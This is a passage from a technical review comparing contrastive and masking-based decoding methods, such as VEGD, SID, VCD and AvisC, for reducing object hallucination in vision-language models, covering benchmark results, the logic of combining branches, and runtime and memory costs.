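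On adversarial COCO questions with InstructBLIP, IAVA raised accuracy from 73.1 to 77.9 percent. Woo and colleagues report 81.6 percent for AvisC from the same starting score. IAVA used a lower contrast strength (α = 1) than AvisC (α = 3), so the extra filter may still help at equal strength. On TextVQA with LLaVA-1.5, IAVA scored 50.4 percent and M3ID scored 51.6 percent, so a reference with no image did slightly better than one built from tokens chosen as irrelevant.

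### Finding the evidence before hiding it

A targeted mask could give a more precise reference, and *Contrast Where It Matters* tests the premise behind it. On adversarial COCO questions, it covered either the object in question or a control region of the same size, and measured how much more the first mask lowered the margin of "yes". The difference was 3.32 for objects that LLaVA-1.5 had correctly recognized, and 0.57 for missed objects matched by category and size. The model's correct answers therefore depend on the region that a targeted mask hides.

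The same experiments raise doubts about how SID finds that region. Attention to the object was similar for correct and incorrect answers in the early layers, where SID takes its scores, and differed most in the middle layers. Averaging all heads, as SID does, located the object in 27.8 percent of cases, while a few selected heads located it in 63.2 percent. The all-head average did not come from layer 3, which SID uses, so 27.8 percent is only a rough guide to SID's accuracy.

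The paper's method, Visual Evidence-Guided Decoding (VEGD), uses six heads from layers 10 to 20, chosen for attending strongly to the image and focusing on a few connected areas. VEGD averages their attention maps, covers the areas with above-average scores in a uniform color, and uses the covered image for the second branch. It increases attention to the same areas in the last seven layers of both branches.

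Questions about absent objects need a different treatment, because there is no object to hide. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of 1,500 such questions. For 136 of these errors, the experimenters found both a similar question that the model had answered correctly and suitable control regions. Covering the present object that attracted the most unusual attention corrected 23.5 percent of these 136 errors, while covering a control region corrected 2.2 percent. Some hallucinations therefore start from something visible, such as a motorcycle when the question is about a bicycle.

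Ordinary subtraction would make such an error worse. Covering the misleading object lowered the "yes" margin by an average of 0.75 more than covering the control region did. If the full branch has a margin of *m* and the masked branch has *m* − 0.75, subtraction with α = 1 gives 2*m* − (*m* − 0.75) = *m* + 0.75, which favors the wrong answer more strongly. MACD has the same problem when its mask hides a plate and the question is about an absent fork.

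VEGD avoids this by subtracting the masked branch's scores only when the two branches' probabilities differ by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it adds three times those scores to the full branch's. In the example above, addition gives *m* + 3(*m* − 0.75) = 4*m* − 2.25, which turns a "yes" into a "no" when *m* is below about 0.56. Hiding an object that is really there usually causes a larger difference, so VEGD is more likely to subtract and strengthen the correct "yes".

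On adversarial COCO questions, the masked branch alone raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.9 to 80.4 percent, and the extra attention in both branches raised it to 81.4. But these experiments use sampling, and adding the branches multiplies any margin they share by four, which makes sampling much less random. Huo and colleagues measured 79.3 percent for plain greedy decoding on the same type of questions. The gain over greedy decoding may therefore be small, and the main ablation doesn't separate the effects of the mask and the rule for combining the branches.

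VEGD's caption results are encouraging. With a limit of 128 tokens, it lowered the sentence-level CHAIR score from 53.0 to 48.4 and raised recall from 71.1 to 78.6 percent. In the same experiments, VCD and AvisC raised the CHAIR score to 58.8 and 58.4, respectively. The comparison does not include SID, and *CONCOR* includes neither VEGD nor MACD's learned masks. *CONCOR*'s poor result for VCD therefore applies to noise over the whole image and does not show how a mask aimed at the relevant object would perform.

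### The cost of a second branch

Pruning has a clearer advantage in speed. Huo and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial POPE questions, using the same type of GPU for every method.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 494 | 15.7 |
| SID, 10% of visual tokens kept | 668 | 15.8 |
| SID, 40% of visual tokens kept | 704 | 15.8 |
| VCD | 904 | 16.8 |
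| ICD | 974 | 16.8 |

For one-word answers, SID takes 35 percent longer than ordinary decoding and VCD takes 83 percent longer. SID is faster than VCD because most layers of its reference branch process only a fraction of the visual tokens. In a caption, however, SID selects new visual tokens for every word, so the software may have to repeat computations whose results it could otherwise reuse. A targeted mask also needs an extra step to find the evidence. VEGD finds it with one additional pass before it begins to answer, while MACD needs an object detector and at least one gradient step.

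*VASparse* (Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids nearly all the computation of the second branch by randomly masking visual tokens and passing the embeddings straight to the model's output head, skipping all the decoder layers. The resulting reference is harder to interpret as a counterfactual. The layers that would combine the remaining visual evidence with the question never run, so the reference doesn't show how the model would answer with less evidence.
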